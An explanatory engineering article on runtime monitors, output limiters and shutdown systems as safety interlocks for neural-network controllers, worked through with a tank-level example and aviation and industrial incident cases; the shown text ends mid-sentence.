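# Runtime monitors and output limiters as safety interlocks for neural-network controllers

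## What a safety interlock is and why a neural-network controller needs one

A safety interlock is a mechanism that blocks or forces an action whenever a defined condition holds, whatever the machine's controller commands. Factory presses, railways and nuclear power stations all have them. Engineers now want interlocks for controllers that are neural networks, programs whose behaviour comes from training on examples rather than from written rules. A neural network can control an aircraft, a vehicle or a chemical process well, but nobody can list in advance the situations in which it will fail. Engineers can still use the network if they place an interlock, a simpler and separate mechanism, between it and the machine to check, bound or override its commands.

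A revolving drum in a factory is a simple example of a machine that needs a safety interlock. A motor turns the drum, and anyone who reaches in while it turns may lose a hand. Under US rules, which the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) summarises in *General Requirements*, the drum needs an enclosure connected to the drive, so that the drum cannot turn unless the enclosure is in place, even if the operator presses the start button.

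The drum illustrates most of the field's vocabulary. The drum and its motor are the plant, the machine or process under control, and whatever commands the motor (a person, a circuit, a program) is the controller. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) defines a hazard as a circumstance with an unacceptably high risk of leading to harm, which here is a turning drum within reach of a hand. The safety function is the specific action that must happen to prevent the harm, such as cutting the drive when the enclosure opens. Engineers specify safety functions with numbers. The International Electrotechnical Commission, which publishes the general standard for electronic safety systems, IEC 61508, introduces the term with the example of a valve that must open within 2 seconds once the pressure in a vessel reaches 2.6 bar (IEC, 2022). A safeguard is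 any equipment or procedure that somebody credits with preventing the harm, and two safeguards are independent if no single fault disables both.

Some safety devices are not interlocks. OSHA's *Safeguarding Equipment and Protecting Employees from Amputations* ranks devices that only detect a hand in the danger zone below those that keep it out. It does not count emergency stop buttons as machine safeguarding, because a button does nothing until an employee recognises the danger and presses it. OSHA also warns that people can easily defeat some interlocked guards.

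The distinction between detecting and acting needs more care when the controller is a neural network. A runtime monitor detects violations by checking, while the plant runs, whether the commands or the plant's state satisfy a safety property. It can fail to intervene when the controller has violated the property, or intervene when there is no danger. A monitor also needs something to act on its output, such as a backup controller, a simpler, trusted controller that takes over from the network.

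An output limiter alters the command itself. In *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021), the network produces a desired input, the plant receives an actual input, and the mechanism between them should keep the actual input as close to the desired one as safety permits. The crudest limiter is a clamp. If the actuator accepts commands from −1 to 1, the clamp converts a command u to max(−1, min(1, u)), so 1.7 becomes 1 and 0.4 stays 0.4.

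A shutdown system ends normal operation. The glossary of the American Institute of Chemical Engineers describes an *emergency sequence* as an automatic sequence, triggered by an interlock, that starts, stops, opens or closes equipment to make the process safe. This works only if the plant has a safe state to move to. Rausand notes in *System Reliability Theory* that some safe states last only while something continues to control the plant. An aircraft in flight cannot be made safe by stopping it, as a rotating drum can.

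### A tank with a network on its valve

Suppose, for example, that a tank's level must stay below 10.0 m. A neural network reads the level and sets the inflow valve to a value u between 0 (shut) and 1 (fully open). A fully open valve raises the level by 0.05 m per second and takes 4 s to close fully. The owners may use a network because it keeps the tank nearly full while downstream demand fluctuates, which a simple rule does badly.

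The safety function is to close the inflow before the level reaches 10.0 m. A monitor could compare the level with a trip point below the limit and hand the valve to a backup controller whose only command is "shut". A limiter could lower the highest permitted u as the tank fills. A shutdown system could close a separate valve in the supply pipe and stop the pump. A plain clamp on u would not prevent an overflow, because u = 1 is a legal command even at 9.99 m, so the limiter has to use the level as well as the command.

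The interlock also has to allow for the valve's delay. At 9.95 m with the valve wide open, the tank has not overflowed, but at full flow it will reach the limit in one second, and the valve takes four seconds to shut. Even if the valve starts closing immediately, the level will rise by more than the remaining 5 cm. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour, which has not hit the wall but certainly will. They therefore distinguish the states that break no rule at the moment from the safe set, which contains the states from which the available control can still prevent harm. An interlock has to keep the plant inside the safe set, which takes some calculation even for a tank.

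On 10 December 2005, a petrol tank was being filled at the Buncefield depot in England. A level gauge monitored the tank, and an independent high-level switch was meant to stop the flow automatically as a backup. According to the official inquiry, the Competent Authority Strategic Management Group's *Buncefield*, the gauge stuck and the switch was inoperable, so the tank overflowed. The resulting explosion killed nobody but injured 43 people and forced about 2,000 from their homes and workplaces, according to the Institution of Chemical Engineers (IChemE). The accident did not involve a neural network, but it shows that an interlock can itself fail, so engineers need a way to say how often.

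### Failure per hour, failure on demand

*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) distinguishes two measures of reliability. For a system that actively controls a dangerous process, the natural measure is the failure rate, such as failures per hour. For a safety system that acts only when something else has gone wrong, it is the probability of failure on demand, the chance that the system does not work when called upon. IEC 61508 makes much the same distinction. In the passages reprinted in Omron's *What Is A Mode Of Operation?*, a chemical plant's protection system responds to demands, while fly-by-wire control of an aircraft's flight surfaces operates continuously.

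In the tank example, the network has a failure rate and the high-level cut-off has a probability of failing on demand. If the network drives the level towards the limit once a year and the cut-off fails on one demand in a hundred, the tank overflows about once a century. This calculation depends heavily on the assumption that whatever misled the network has not also disabled the cut-off. Safeguards appeal to engineers because neither part has to be nearly perfect, and a test programme can support a figure like one in a hundred. About 300 realistic demands without a failure would support it at 95 per cent confidence.

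Some applications require far higher reliability. The best-known target comes from civil aviation, where a catastrophic failure must be so unlikely that nobody expects one in the whole operating life of all aircraft of a type. Bloomfield and Rushby put that life at 10⁸ to 10⁹ flights of about 90 minutes each, which gives a permissible rate of roughly 10⁻⁹ failures per hour. They think self-driving cars may end up with a similar target, because the public is unlikely to accept a machine that is only somewhat safer than a human driver.

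Why not simply test until the number is established? Take an observer who knows nothing about a system except that it has run for t₀ hours without failing. Littlewood and Strigini show that the probability of its surviving a further t hours is then

t₀ / (t₀ + t).

Setting t equal to t₀ gives a probability of one half. So for an even chance of a billion trouble-free hours, testers must first observe a billion trouble-free hours, or about 115,000 years. Running 1,000 copies in parallel would still take more than a century. An even chance is also too low for a passenger aircraft, and a 90 per cent chance would require nine times as much testing.

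In 1993, two NASA engineers, Butler and Finelli, reached the same conclusion using classical statistics in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They calculated that if software had a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ over a ten-hour flight, the expected time to the first failure would be over a million years when testing one copy, and 114 years when testing 10,000 copies. They also considered the objection that software improves as engineers find and repair faults. Extrapolating from the failure records of six programs, they found that the last bug that needed fixing would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years to appear, depending on the program.

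Slow systems that can be tested quickly are an exception. If a system receives one input a day and a test takes a tenth of a second, Butler and Finelli's figure drops to 1.3 years. But a tank controller that issues a command every second would need about 114,000 years of testing at the same test speed.

Computers have become much faster since then, and Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, accept that testers can now simulate very long periods of operation. The remaining doubts are whether the simulated environment is faithful and whether the program that marks each test as passed or failed is correct. They also say they never set one numerical ceiling for all systems. What testing can establish depends on the system and the available evidence about it, so the billion-hour argument is no reason to avoid testing a tank controller against a target of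 one failure in ten years.

### What a trained network lacks

Airliners fly with software in critical roles, and their safety record is good. The formula above applies to an observer who knows nothing else, but the people who certify aircraft have also examined the requirements, the design and the code, and have reasons to believe that few or no faults remain. Bloomfield and Rushby calculate that if this examination leaves assessors 95 per cent confident that the software contains no faults, n hours of failure-free testing make a further 10n failure-free hours likely. Without that prior confidence, an observer could expect only n more, at even odds. A manufacturer can also build confidence in stages. A new fleet might fly 10⁵ hours in its first year, and confidence for that period takes only 10⁴ hours of testing. That year's experience then supports the claim for the next.

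The strength of this argument is open to dispute because it depends on the 95 per cent prior confidence, and Littlewood and Strigini doubted in 1993 that anyone could justify such confidence in complex software. In their example, an observer who wants to claim a median life of 10⁶ hours after 10³ hours of testing must more or less believe in the 10⁶ beforehand. But both pairs of researchers agree that very strong claims need a source of confidence other than watching the system run.

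For a trained network, that source is mostly missing. No engineer chose its internal steps, so an assessor has no chain to follow from requirement to design to code. Training adjusts the network by experiment until it does well on a large but limited set of examples, and Bloomfield and Rushby judge the result too opaque to support the understanding that assurance needs. Mathematical proof could in principle replace inspection. Hobbs and colleagues point to notable work on provably safe network controllers, but find that the complexity of such systems often rules out rigorous guarantees. Winther and Fredriksen, in *Safe AI vs Safe use of AI* (2025), did not consider formal verification practical for networks with large numbers of parameters. The assessor of a network is therefore close to the position of the ignorant observer, with little more to rely on than t₀ / (t₀ + t).

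### Where the assurance should sit

One response is to work on the network until it deserves trust. Winther and Fredriksen call this aim "safe AI". Bloomfield and Rushby call it the trustworthiness perspective, which means claiming assurance for networks that engineers have suitably developed, analysed, tested, augmented or restricted. Both pairs of researchers prefer the alternative. One example of this work is AMLAS, a six-stage method by Hawkins and colleagues for gathering evidence about a machine-learning component during its development and using that evidence to argue that the component is safe in its setting.

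The alternative is "safe use of AI", or the dependability perspective. In its pure form, it does not rely on the network behaving well, and all the assurance comes from what surrounds the network. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, want engineers to treat AI components as untrusted black boxes with checks or guards outside them, and they call the alignment of opaque networks an intractable problem. This approach is practical because the guard's proof does not depend on the network. Hobbs and colleagues observe that verifying the guard gets no harder as the controller grows more complex, and that the work need not be repeated when the controller changes. The tank's owners could retrain their network every week and the safety argument for the cut-off would still hold. The position is still current. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical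 Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) proposes using large AI models to help write runtime monitors, but keeps the models themselves outside the part of the system that the safety argument relies on.

Winther and Fredriksen favour guarding the network's outputs, but they acknowledge a drawback. The monitor discards every command it cannot recognise as acceptable, including commands better than any a conventional algorithm would have produced. It therefore limits how sophisticated the network's control can be. Suppose the tank's monitor rejects any u above 0.5 once the level passes 9 m. If the network detects signs of a large draw-off in the next minute and commands the valve wide open at 9.2 m to meet it, the monitor will reject the command. This intervention is unneeded, and it blocks the skill for which the owners bought the network.

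Their remedy is to monitor the plant's state instead of the network's commands, and to intervene at the last moment that still prevents harm. The network's commands are then unrestricted while the state is inside the safe set. This works only if the plant changes slowly enough for the intervention to take effect in time. They add that where an independent safety function already exists, a malfunctioning network is mostly a reliability problem, because it trips the safety function too often and stops production, which is expensive but hurts nobody.

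The approach is weaker when the guard has to perceive something complicated. A tank's cut-off needs only the signal from a float switch, but a guard for a self-driving car has to locate pedestrians. Winther and Fredriksen suggest that radar or laser ranging with simple rules could handle collision avoidance, and that a cable in the road could keep a car in its lane. That seems optimistic for ordinary streets. Bloomfield and Rushby concede that such guards are hard to build without AI in them, and conclude that both perspectives are necessary, with a spectrum between them.

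Even for the tank, where we give "no credit for the network", the network's quality still matters. Hobbs and colleagues caution that designers still need some confidence in the main controller, and that a guard should add to that confidence. The cut-off that fails once in a hundred demands gave one overflow in a century because the network needed it once a year. If bad retraining produced a network that needed it every hour, the same cut-off would let the tank overflow about every four days.

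## Choosing what the monitor checks and when it must act

How well the tank's cut-off works depends on the condition that triggers it. Its designer has to decide whether the monitor should read the network's command, the level in the tank or the activity inside the network, and at what value it should act.

### Commands or states

A monitor that checks the command can reject a bad one before the valve moves. For some harms, no later check would help. Hobbs and colleagues mention control inputs that would accelerate an aircraft hard enough to damage its structure, and by the time an accelerometer registers such an input, the damage may be done. However, a command check also rejects good commands that its designer did not foresee, a drawback that Winther and Fredriksen raised. Like the limiter, a command check on the tank would have to read the level.

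Winther and Fredriksen's remedy is a state check, which doesn't restrict the network until the plant nears a limit. It also covers faults outside the network. If the valve sticks open, the network may correctly command "shut" while the tank keeps filling, and the monitor can detect the problem only from the level. But a state check needs a trustworthy sensor and a margin, because the plant is already heading for harm when the monitor acts and will keep moving for a while afterwards.

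### The edge of the safe set

The size of that margin follows from the safe set. In the exact definition that Hobbs and colleagues give, a plant that starts inside the set can stay inside for ever, without breaking a rule, using only control that its actuators can deliver. The safe set therefore depends on the brakes, valves or engines as much as on the rule. (Usage varies. *Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair* (2026) applies "safe set" to every state outside the unsafe ones, which would include the car two feet from the wall at 100 miles per hour.)

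A vehicle approaching an obstacle at speed s needs s²/2 metres to stop if it can brake at 1 m/s². At distance d, it is in the safe set if s² ≤ 2d, and at any higher speed a collision is certain.

The tank works the same way, with the valve's opening in place of speed. Let h be the level and p the opening, from 0 to 1. The valve needs 4p seconds to close, and if it closes at a steady rate the average inflow during that time is half the initial one. Ignoring any outflow, the level rises by a further 0.05 × p × 4p / 2 = 0.10p² metres. The safe set is therefore

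h + 0.10p² ≤ 10.0.

With the valve fully open, the edge lies at 9.90 m. A monitor that waited for 10.0 m would only record the overflow.

A real monitor has to act earlier still, because it takes time to react and its sensor may read low. Suppose detection takes 1 s, during which the level can rise 0.05 m, and the sensor may be wrong by 0.05 m. The trip point is then

10.0 − 0.05 (detection) − 0.10 (valve closing) − 0.05 (sensor error) = 9.80 m.

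A slower valve lowers it by 2.5 cm for every extra second of closing time:

| Time to close | Rise while closing | Trip point |
|---|---|---|
| 4 s | 0.10 m | 9.80 m |
| 8 s | 0.20 m | 9.70 m |
| 12 s | 0.30 m | 9.60 m |
| 20 s | 0.50 m | 9.40 m |

If wear slows the valve from 4 s to 12 s and nobody changes the setting, the level can reach 10.20 m even when the monitor trips on time at 9.80 m.

The fixed trip point assumes a fully open valve, which is often too pessimistic. A monitor that also reads the valve's position could wait longer. With the valve half open, the same arithmetic gives a trip point of about 9.86 m, allowing for the network to open the valve further during the one-second delay. This adds 6 cm of usable depth, but the monitor then relies on a second sensor that can fail.

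Acting too early can also cause problems. According to Hobbs and colleagues, the designers of the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which pulls F-16 fighters out of dives, decided how late it should intervene using "time available", where zero meant a recovery that would just scrape the ground. In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground at various speeds and angles and pulled up when they reached the limit of their comfort. The designers used the results to set a criterion of 1.5 seconds. If the system acted with less time available than that, an alert pilot would already have pulled up, so the intervention was not a nuisance. One pilot said that a single false pull-up would probably make pilots switch the system off. For lift doors, acting too early is the lesser problem, because a door that reopens needlessly does little harm, while a missed passenger may be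 hurt.

### Plants without a simple formula

The tank has two state variables, and engineers can compute its safe set exactly. With more variables, they can still try to compute the safe set in advance and store it as a formula. Checking a state then takes almost no time, but the methods scale badly and tend to produce a set much smaller than the true one, so the monitor intervenes too often. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) mentions training a neural network to estimate the region from which a backup controller can recover, and advises certifying that network before relying on it.

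The alternative is forward prediction, in which the monitor simulates at every step what would happen if the backup controller took over now. It accepts the present state if the simulated plant breaks no rule and ends in a condition it can maintain indefinitely. For the tank, the monitor simulates a few seconds of valve closure. A car can end at a standstill, and an aircraft, which cannot stop, can end up flying in a circle. Auto GCAS projects its one manoeuvre (roll the wings level, then pull up at 5 g) and compares the path with a terrain map plus a buffer. Hobbs and colleagues find this approach tractable for plants whose safe set nobody can write down, and easier to update when the plant changes. But the effects of model and measurement errors grow with the length of the simulation, and checking only discrete moments can miss a brief violation between them.

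A single simulated path also ignores uncertainty about the plant's current state and future disturbances. Reachability analysis replaces the path with a set containing every state the plant could reach. If the tank's level is 9.60 ± 0.05 m, then a second later it can be no higher than 9.70 m, whatever the network commands. If the set contains no unsafe states, the plant is safe for that period.

Including the network's actual behaviour makes the set smaller but much harder to compute. Xiang (2021), in *Run-Time Safety Monitoring of Neural-Network-Enabled Dynamical Systems*, notes that some properties of an aircraft collision-avoidance network took more than 100 hours to verify, and therefore uses interval observers, a technique from control theory. An interval observer runs alongside the plant and maintains a lower and an upper bound on each state variable. It corrects both bounds with every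 new measurement, so uncertainty need not accumulate as it does in a long prediction.

To do this, the observer must bound the network's output given only a range for each input. Xiang builds two auxiliary networks from the original's weights, one for each bound. For example, if a neuron computes 2a − 3b, with a between 1 and 2 and b between 0 and 1, its lowest value is −1, from the smallest a and the largest b, and its highest is 4, from the largest a and the smallest b. Repeating this layer by layer yields bounds on the command. These bounds are correct but loose, because the method treats each neuron's inputs as independent. If two neurons both carry the value a and a neuron in the next layer subtracts one from the other, the result is always 0, but the method returns a range from −1 to 1.

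Lan, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Runtime Monitoring and Fault Detection for Neural Network-Controlled Systems*, replaced the auxiliary networks with an optimisation that accounts for these links and finds the tightest possible bounds. They also included disturbances and measurement noise, which Xiang's observer had left out. In their simulation, a small network kept a car at a safe distance from the one ahead, and the optimisation took an average of 0.006 s of each 0.1 s step.

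Their monitor classifies a state as safe only if the whole interval lies in the safe range. Otherwise it returns "undefined", which means that the state is unsafe or that the bounds are too loose to tell. A cautious designer must act on "undefined", so loose bounds cause unneeded interventions. The tank's trip point already follows this rule, because at a reading of 9.80 m the true level could be as high as 9.85 m, the last level from which the delayed cut-off can still succeed.

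In the same simulation, checking a state revealed a fault that checking the command missed. Lan and colleagues added an error of up to 5 m to the leading car's reported position. The following car's command stayed within its computed bounds, but the measured gap between the cars fell outside its predicted interval.

These guarantees hold only while noise and disturbances stay within the limits the designer assumed. The observer also needs the network's weights, so the tank's owners would have to update the monitor after every weekly retraining, losing one of the main advantages of an external guard. Assuming that the network may command any value from 0 to 1 avoids this problem but gives wider bounds.

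### Checking a learned certificate during operation

Engineers can also prove safety with a certificate, a function B that assigns a number to every state. In the most common kind, a barrier function, B is at least zero in every starting state and negative in every unsafe one, and it never goes from positive to negative as the controlled plant runs. B may fall, but the maximum rate at which it may do so shrinks to zero as B approaches zero.

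For the tank, B = 10.0 − h − 0.10p² will do. While the valve closes, h rises at 0.05p metres per second and the term 0.10p² falls at exactly the same rate, so B stays constant. If B is at least zero when the valve starts to close, the tank cannot overflow. (Designers can also use such functions to adjust commands, as the next section explains.)

For most plants, nobody can write B by hand, so researchers train a second network to serve as B. This network may be wrong, so it must be checked. Checking every state becomes impractical as the number of variables grows. If one dimension needs 100 test points, six dimensions need a trillion, while a single path through the same space needs only about 100. In *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically*, Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu (2025) therefore check B only around the plant's current state, while the plant runs.

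At each step, the monitor computes a region containing every state the plant could reach within a set horizon, using only the limits on the control inputs and no knowledge of the controller. If the region contains no unsafe state, the monitor does no further checks at that step. Otherwise, it searches between the current state and the unsafe one for the surface where the certificate B is zero, and checks the certificate's conditions there. It can do this quickly because the certificate is a network of neurons that either pass their input on or output zero. For any fixed pattern of active neurons, the network is linear and the conditions become simple inequalities. The monitor checks one pattern, then moves outwards through neighbouring patterns, and triggers a fail-safe response if any of them fails.

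The prediction horizon must cover the fail-safe response time plus two monitoring intervals, one for the computation and one for the wait until the next result. A tank monitor that runs once a second would have to predict 6 s ahead if the valve needs 4 s to respond.

Henzinger and colleagues tested the method on a simulated satellite approaching another in orbit, with six state variables and a new command every 0.1 s. An established tool for checking certificates in advance took 50 s on their smallest network and had not finished a larger one after two hours. The runtime monitor averaged under 16 ms per step, even when predicting 20 s ahead. For a certificate that the advance check had shown to be faulty, the monitor raised warnings on 5 of 323 runs with a 4 s horizon and on 181 with a 20 s horizon. It raised none for the two certificates that had passed the advance check.

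The averages don't establish the guarantee, which requires even the slowest step to finish in time. Henzinger and colleagues acknowledge that the monitor has more work near the edge of the certified region, where it may have many patterns to check, and that a plant already close to the edge may leave the region before the fail-safe response takes effect. A warning does not prove that the plant is in danger, since a certificate can be faulty in states the plant never reaches.

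### Monitors that detect unfamiliarity

All of these methods need a definition of what is unsafe. Other monitors need no such definition and instead look for signs that the network is operating outside the conditions it was trained on. In *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (2023), Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues distinguish monitors of AI components, which largely detect inputs unlike the training data, from system-level monitors, which evaluate predefined conditions on the system's behaviour.

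In *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns*, Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka (2018) built a monitor for image classifiers. After training the network, they ran the training images through it again and recorded which neurons in a late layer were active for each correctly classified image. In operation, the monitor raises a warning if the current pattern differs from every stored pattern for the predicted class by more than a chosen number of neurons.

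On handwritten digits, the network misclassified 1.19 per cent of the validation images. At its strictest setting, the monitor flagged 7.66 per cent of all images, and the network had misclassified about one in nine of those. At its loosest setting, it flagged 0.6 per cent, and the network had misclassified nearly a third of those. These figures imply that the monitor caught about two thirds of the network's mistakes at the strictest setting and about a sixth at the loosest. On traffic signs, the network had misclassified between 10 and 55 per cent of the flagged images, depending on the setting.

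So most warnings were false alarms at nearly every setting, and many errors produced no warning. This is to be expected, because the monitor measures how unfamiliar an input is. If the tank's level is 3 m and the pattern of demand is absent from the network's training data, the monitor will raise an alarm although nothing can go wrong for two minutes. It will raise no alarm if a familiar pattern leads the network to hold the valve open at 9.85 m, because even correctly classifying an input as familiar places no bound on u.

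Such monitors can still help where no sensor measures the dangerous quantity directly, as when a camera is used to look for pedestrians. Developers also learn from frequent warnings that conditions have drifted away from the training data. Bensalem and colleagues want monitors at both levels, so that a system can ignore a misclassified object that doesn't affect its control decision. An unfamiliarity alarm for the tank might call an operator, but the cut-off should depend on the tank's level.

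### A working monitor with the wrong property

A monitor can meet its specification and still fail to protect anyone. In *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, Littlewood and Rushby (2012) examine two aircraft incidents in which the problem was what the designers had chosen to monitor and how the system used the result. Neither system contained a neural network.

On 8 February 2005, an Airbus A340 was flying from Hong Kong to London when, about 11 hours after take-off, one engine ran down and another began to lose power. The crew landed safely in Amsterdam on three engines. *Aircraft Accident Report 4/2007*, from Britain's Air Accidents Investigation Branch (AAIB, 2007), traces the emergency to the two computers that moved fuel between the tanks. The computer in charge had lost its outputs about eight hours earlier, so it could no longer command the pumps or warn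 the crew. The aircraft carried enough fuel, but in the wrong tanks, and the crew could not tell this from the total on their display.

A separate unit provided a backup low-fuel signal, which would trigger when the tank feeding the first engine fell to between 704 and 840 kg. But the warning computer ignored this signal unless both fuel computers had failed, and it treated one as still working. Littlewood and Rushby suggest that the designers wanted to avoid false alarms, since the fuel computers had more sensor data and could judge the level better. The AAIB recommended that the backup signal should always trigger a warning. It also asked US regulators to check that low-fuel warnings on large aircraft were independent of fuel control and quantity indication, in a recommendation reproduced in the CAA's *Follow-up Action on Occurrence Report*.

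Littlewood and Rushby also criticise the property the monitor checked, because a nearly empty engine tank is a late and unreliable sign that the fuel system has failed. An incorrect distribution of fuel among the tanks would have shown up much earlier in the flight, and they think checking for this would be unlikely to cause false alarms.

A monitor can also intervene when it shouldn't, as happened on American Airlines Flight 903. On 12 May 1997, the Airbus A300 stalled near West Palm Beach, rolled steeply left and right and dropped more than 3,000 feet. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) explains in its *Safety Recommendation* (1998) that the computers driving the cockpit displays checked their data for plausibility, and reset themselves if the roll angle changed by more than 40 degrees per second. The aircraft really was rolling that fast. The captain reported losing the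 main displays for 2 to 3 seconds, and the first officer said it happened "when the situation was at its gravest". The NTSB recommended changing the software so that an upset could not trigger a reset.

Littlewood and Rushby point out that this monitor correctly detected a high roll rate, as its designers had specified. The mistake was to treat a high roll rate as evidence of faulty data. They conclude that demanding a nearly perfect monitor achieves little when the property it checks is a poor indicator of the event that matters.

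They propose taking the monitored properties from the system's safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the whole system is safe. Software requirements mostly describe tasks, such as transferring fuel when a tank falls below some level, and well-tested software usually performs them correctly. When something goes wrong, the error is often in the requirements themselves. A safety case contains claims that must remain true, such as that the fuel is acceptably distributed, and the assumptions behind them.

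The assumptions behind a trip point are worth monitoring too. The tank's trip point was set on the assumption that the inflow never raises the level by more than 0.05 m per second. If a second pump doubles the flow, the level will reach 10.10 m even if the sensor is accurate and the cut-off trips correctly at 9.80 m. An additional alarm for any rise faster than 0.05 m per second would show that the assumption no longer held while the tank was still half empty.

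Sometimes there is no good property for a monitor to check. Littlewood and Rushby doubt that anyone could have built a much better monitor for Flight 903 from the data available in that part of the aircraft, and they think a monitor was probably the wrong design there. They would have considered larger changes, such as a fault-tolerant data connection, or checksums that reveal corrupted data without requiring a judgement about how fast an airliner can roll.

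## Limiting the network's output

An output limiter acts on every command the network sends, whereas a cut-off acts only when the level reaches the trip point. The network stays in control but has less freedom near the edge of the safe set. Limiters range from a fixed minimum and maximum to an optimisation that a computer solves many times a second. The more elaborate ones block fewer useful commands, but they need more knowledge of the plant, and that knowledge can be wrong.

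### Fixed bounds

A clamp returns the network's command if it is within set bounds, and the nearest bound otherwise. Its only input is the command, so it doesn't depend on a sensor that could fail, and its designer only has to know which individual commands would do harm. Hobbs and colleagues also describe smooth clamps such as tanh(u), which turns 1.7 into 0.94. Smooth clamps suit methods that need derivatives, but they also change commands that were already within bounds (0.4 becomes 0.38).

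A fixed bound is enough when a single bad command does the damage, such as a violent control input that overstresses an airframe, but it fails when harm accumulates over many commands. Suppose the tank's owners cap u at 0.5, which lets the level rise by 0.025 m per second. Starting from 9.0 m, 40 one-second commands of 0.5, all within the cap, fill the tank to 10.0 m, the point of overflowing, if nothing flows out. Lowering the cap to 0.1 only increases the number of commands needed to 200. No cap above zero prevents this, because the clamp doesn't take the tank's level into account.

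### Limits on the rate of change

A rate limiter compares each command with the previous one and restricts the difference. With a limit of 0.1 per second, a jump from 0.2 to 0.9 takes seven seconds. The designer has to know how abrupt a change the plant can tolerate. The limit prevents jolts and gives other safeguards time to act, but a valve that opens slowly and stays open still overfills the tank.

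A rate limiter can also do harm by delaying a safe command. If the limit of 0.1 per second also applies to closing, the valve takes 10 s to shut instead of 4 s. The level rises by 0.25 m in that time, but the trip point of 9.80 m allowed for a rise of only 0.10 m. The tank's limiter should therefore slow only the opening of the valve, and the cut-off's command should bypass it.

NASA had a harder problem with its F-15 Intelligent Flight Control System, because no direction of control is always safe in an aircraft. A neural network that kept learning in flight corrected the commands of a more conventional control system to help the pilot handle the aircraft after a failure. *Development and Flight Testing of a Neural Network Based Flight Control System*, by Bomben, Smolka and colleagues, describes 2006 test flights that simulated such failures, for instance by freezing one side of the horizontal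 tail. The network was experimental software on a single computer. According to slides by Bosworth, the project's chief engineer, the control laws ran in a separate system with fourfold redundancy and a higher software class.

The engineers were most worried about a hardover, a command that moves a control surface rapidly to one side and holds it there. *Implementation of an Adaptive Controller System from Concept to Flight Test* (Larson, Burken and colleagues, 2009) describes their first safeguard, which set fixed limits on the aircraft's state, including its angle of attack, roll rate and acceleration. If any value left its range, a monitor switched the aircraft to conventional control. When the engineers injected a nose-up hardover, evidently in the simulator, the monitor tripped at 6 g, but momentum carried the aircraft to about 10.5 g. A roll hardover never tripped the monitor, because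 the sideways acceleration stayed below its limit. Both responses were unacceptable. The pilots had asked that disengaging the network change the acceleration by no more than 2 g vertically and 0.5 g sideways.

The network needed to make small corrections at full speed and, after a failure, to build up a large and lasting one. A plain clamp or rate limit would not have allowed both, so the engineers designed a "floating limiter", which put a moving window around the current correction. Inside the window, the correction could change as fast as the actuators allowed. The window re-centred itself on the correction slowly, so a correction that kept moving in one direction would reach the edge and could then advance only as fast as the window drifted. When the correction reached the edge, the network stopped learning and a timer started. Conventional control took over after 0.10 s at the edge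 in pitch, or 0.25 s in roll or yaw. It also took over immediately if the correction left a wider, fixed range.

The floating limiter reduced the peak from 10.5 g to about 2.3 g. The engineers then simulated many manoeuvres, repeating each one with the hardover starting half a second later each time, so a 20-second manoeuvre gave 40 runs. In one case without the limiter, the aircraft reached 11 g and the load on the forward fuselage exceeded 200 per cent of its design limit. With the limiter, the peak was about 2.5 g and the load stayed well below 80 per cent.

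Choosing the window's settings was difficult. Larson and colleagues wanted tight limits while the network had nothing to correct, looser limits while a failure developed, and different limits again after the aircraft had settled. They set the drift rates separately for each type and size of failure, which was possible because they had chosen the failures themselves. On an aircraft with real damage, the type and size of the failure would first have to be identified. Even with this tuning, the limiter sometimes disengaged the network within a few time steps in simulations of the most severe failures.

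In flight, every engagement and disengagement of the system was benign, and Bomben and colleagues judged the limiter effective. But a correction within limits can still be unhelpful. On a scale where 10 is the worst, one pilot rated precise formation flying at 4 with one side of the tail frozen and the network off. With the network on, he rated sideways control at 7 because aggressive corrections in pitch set off a sideways oscillation.

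The project also tried to run an onboard model of the aircraft's structural loads as a safety monitor. The model did not fit in the flight control processor's memory, and the team later concluded that it would not have been accurate enough.

### Limits that depend on the state

A tank needs a much smaller model. Let h be the level again, and let the limiter allow the level to rise each second by no more than a tenth of the distance remaining to 9.80 m:

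0.05u ≤ 0.1 × (9.80 − h), or u ≤ 2 × (9.80 − h).

This limiter uses the command and the measured level, and its designer must know how fast a given valve opening fills the tank. At 9.5 m the level may rise by 0.03 m per second, so the highest permitted u is 0.6. The limiter cuts a request for 0.9 to 0.6 and passes a request for 0.4 unchanged. Below 9.30 m it permits any opening. As the level rises towards the trip point at 9.80 m, the permitted opening shrinks towards zero, so the level never reaches the trip point and the cut-off doesn't act unless something else has failed.

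The valve must also be able to close at least as fast as the limit falls. The level rises at 0.05u per second, so the bound 2 × (9.80 − h) falls at 0.1u per second, which is at most 0.1. A valve that shuts in 4 s moves 0.25 per second, so it is fast enough.

The designer chooses the factor, here 0.1. A smaller factor restricts the network earlier but closes the valve more gradually. The table assumes that the valve is fully open when the limit takes effect and ignores measurement delays.

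| Factor, per second | Limit takes effect at | Fastest valve movement needed, per second | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 8.80 m | 0.05 | below 9.80 m |
| 0.1 | 9.30 m | 0.1 | below 9.80 m |
| 0.25 | 9.60 m | 0.25 | below 9.80 m |
| 1 | 9.75 m | 1 | 9.85 m |

In the last row, the valve cannot keep up, and the level passes the trip point although every command the limiter sends is correct.

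Unlike a clamp, this limiter fails if its sensor fails. If the level gauge sticks, as the one at Buncefield did, and keeps reading 9.0 m, the limiter will let the network keep the valve fully open until the tank overflows.

### The nearest safe command

The tank's rule is a simple case of the barrier-function condition from the previous section, which limits how fast the function B may fall. Written as a condition on the command, it is

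dB/dt ≥ −α(B),

where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. Here B is simply 9.80 − h, its rate of change is −0.05u, and α(B) = 0.1B, which together give the rule above.

Many commands may satisfy this condition. To interfere as little as possible, the limiter chooses the one closest to the network's request:

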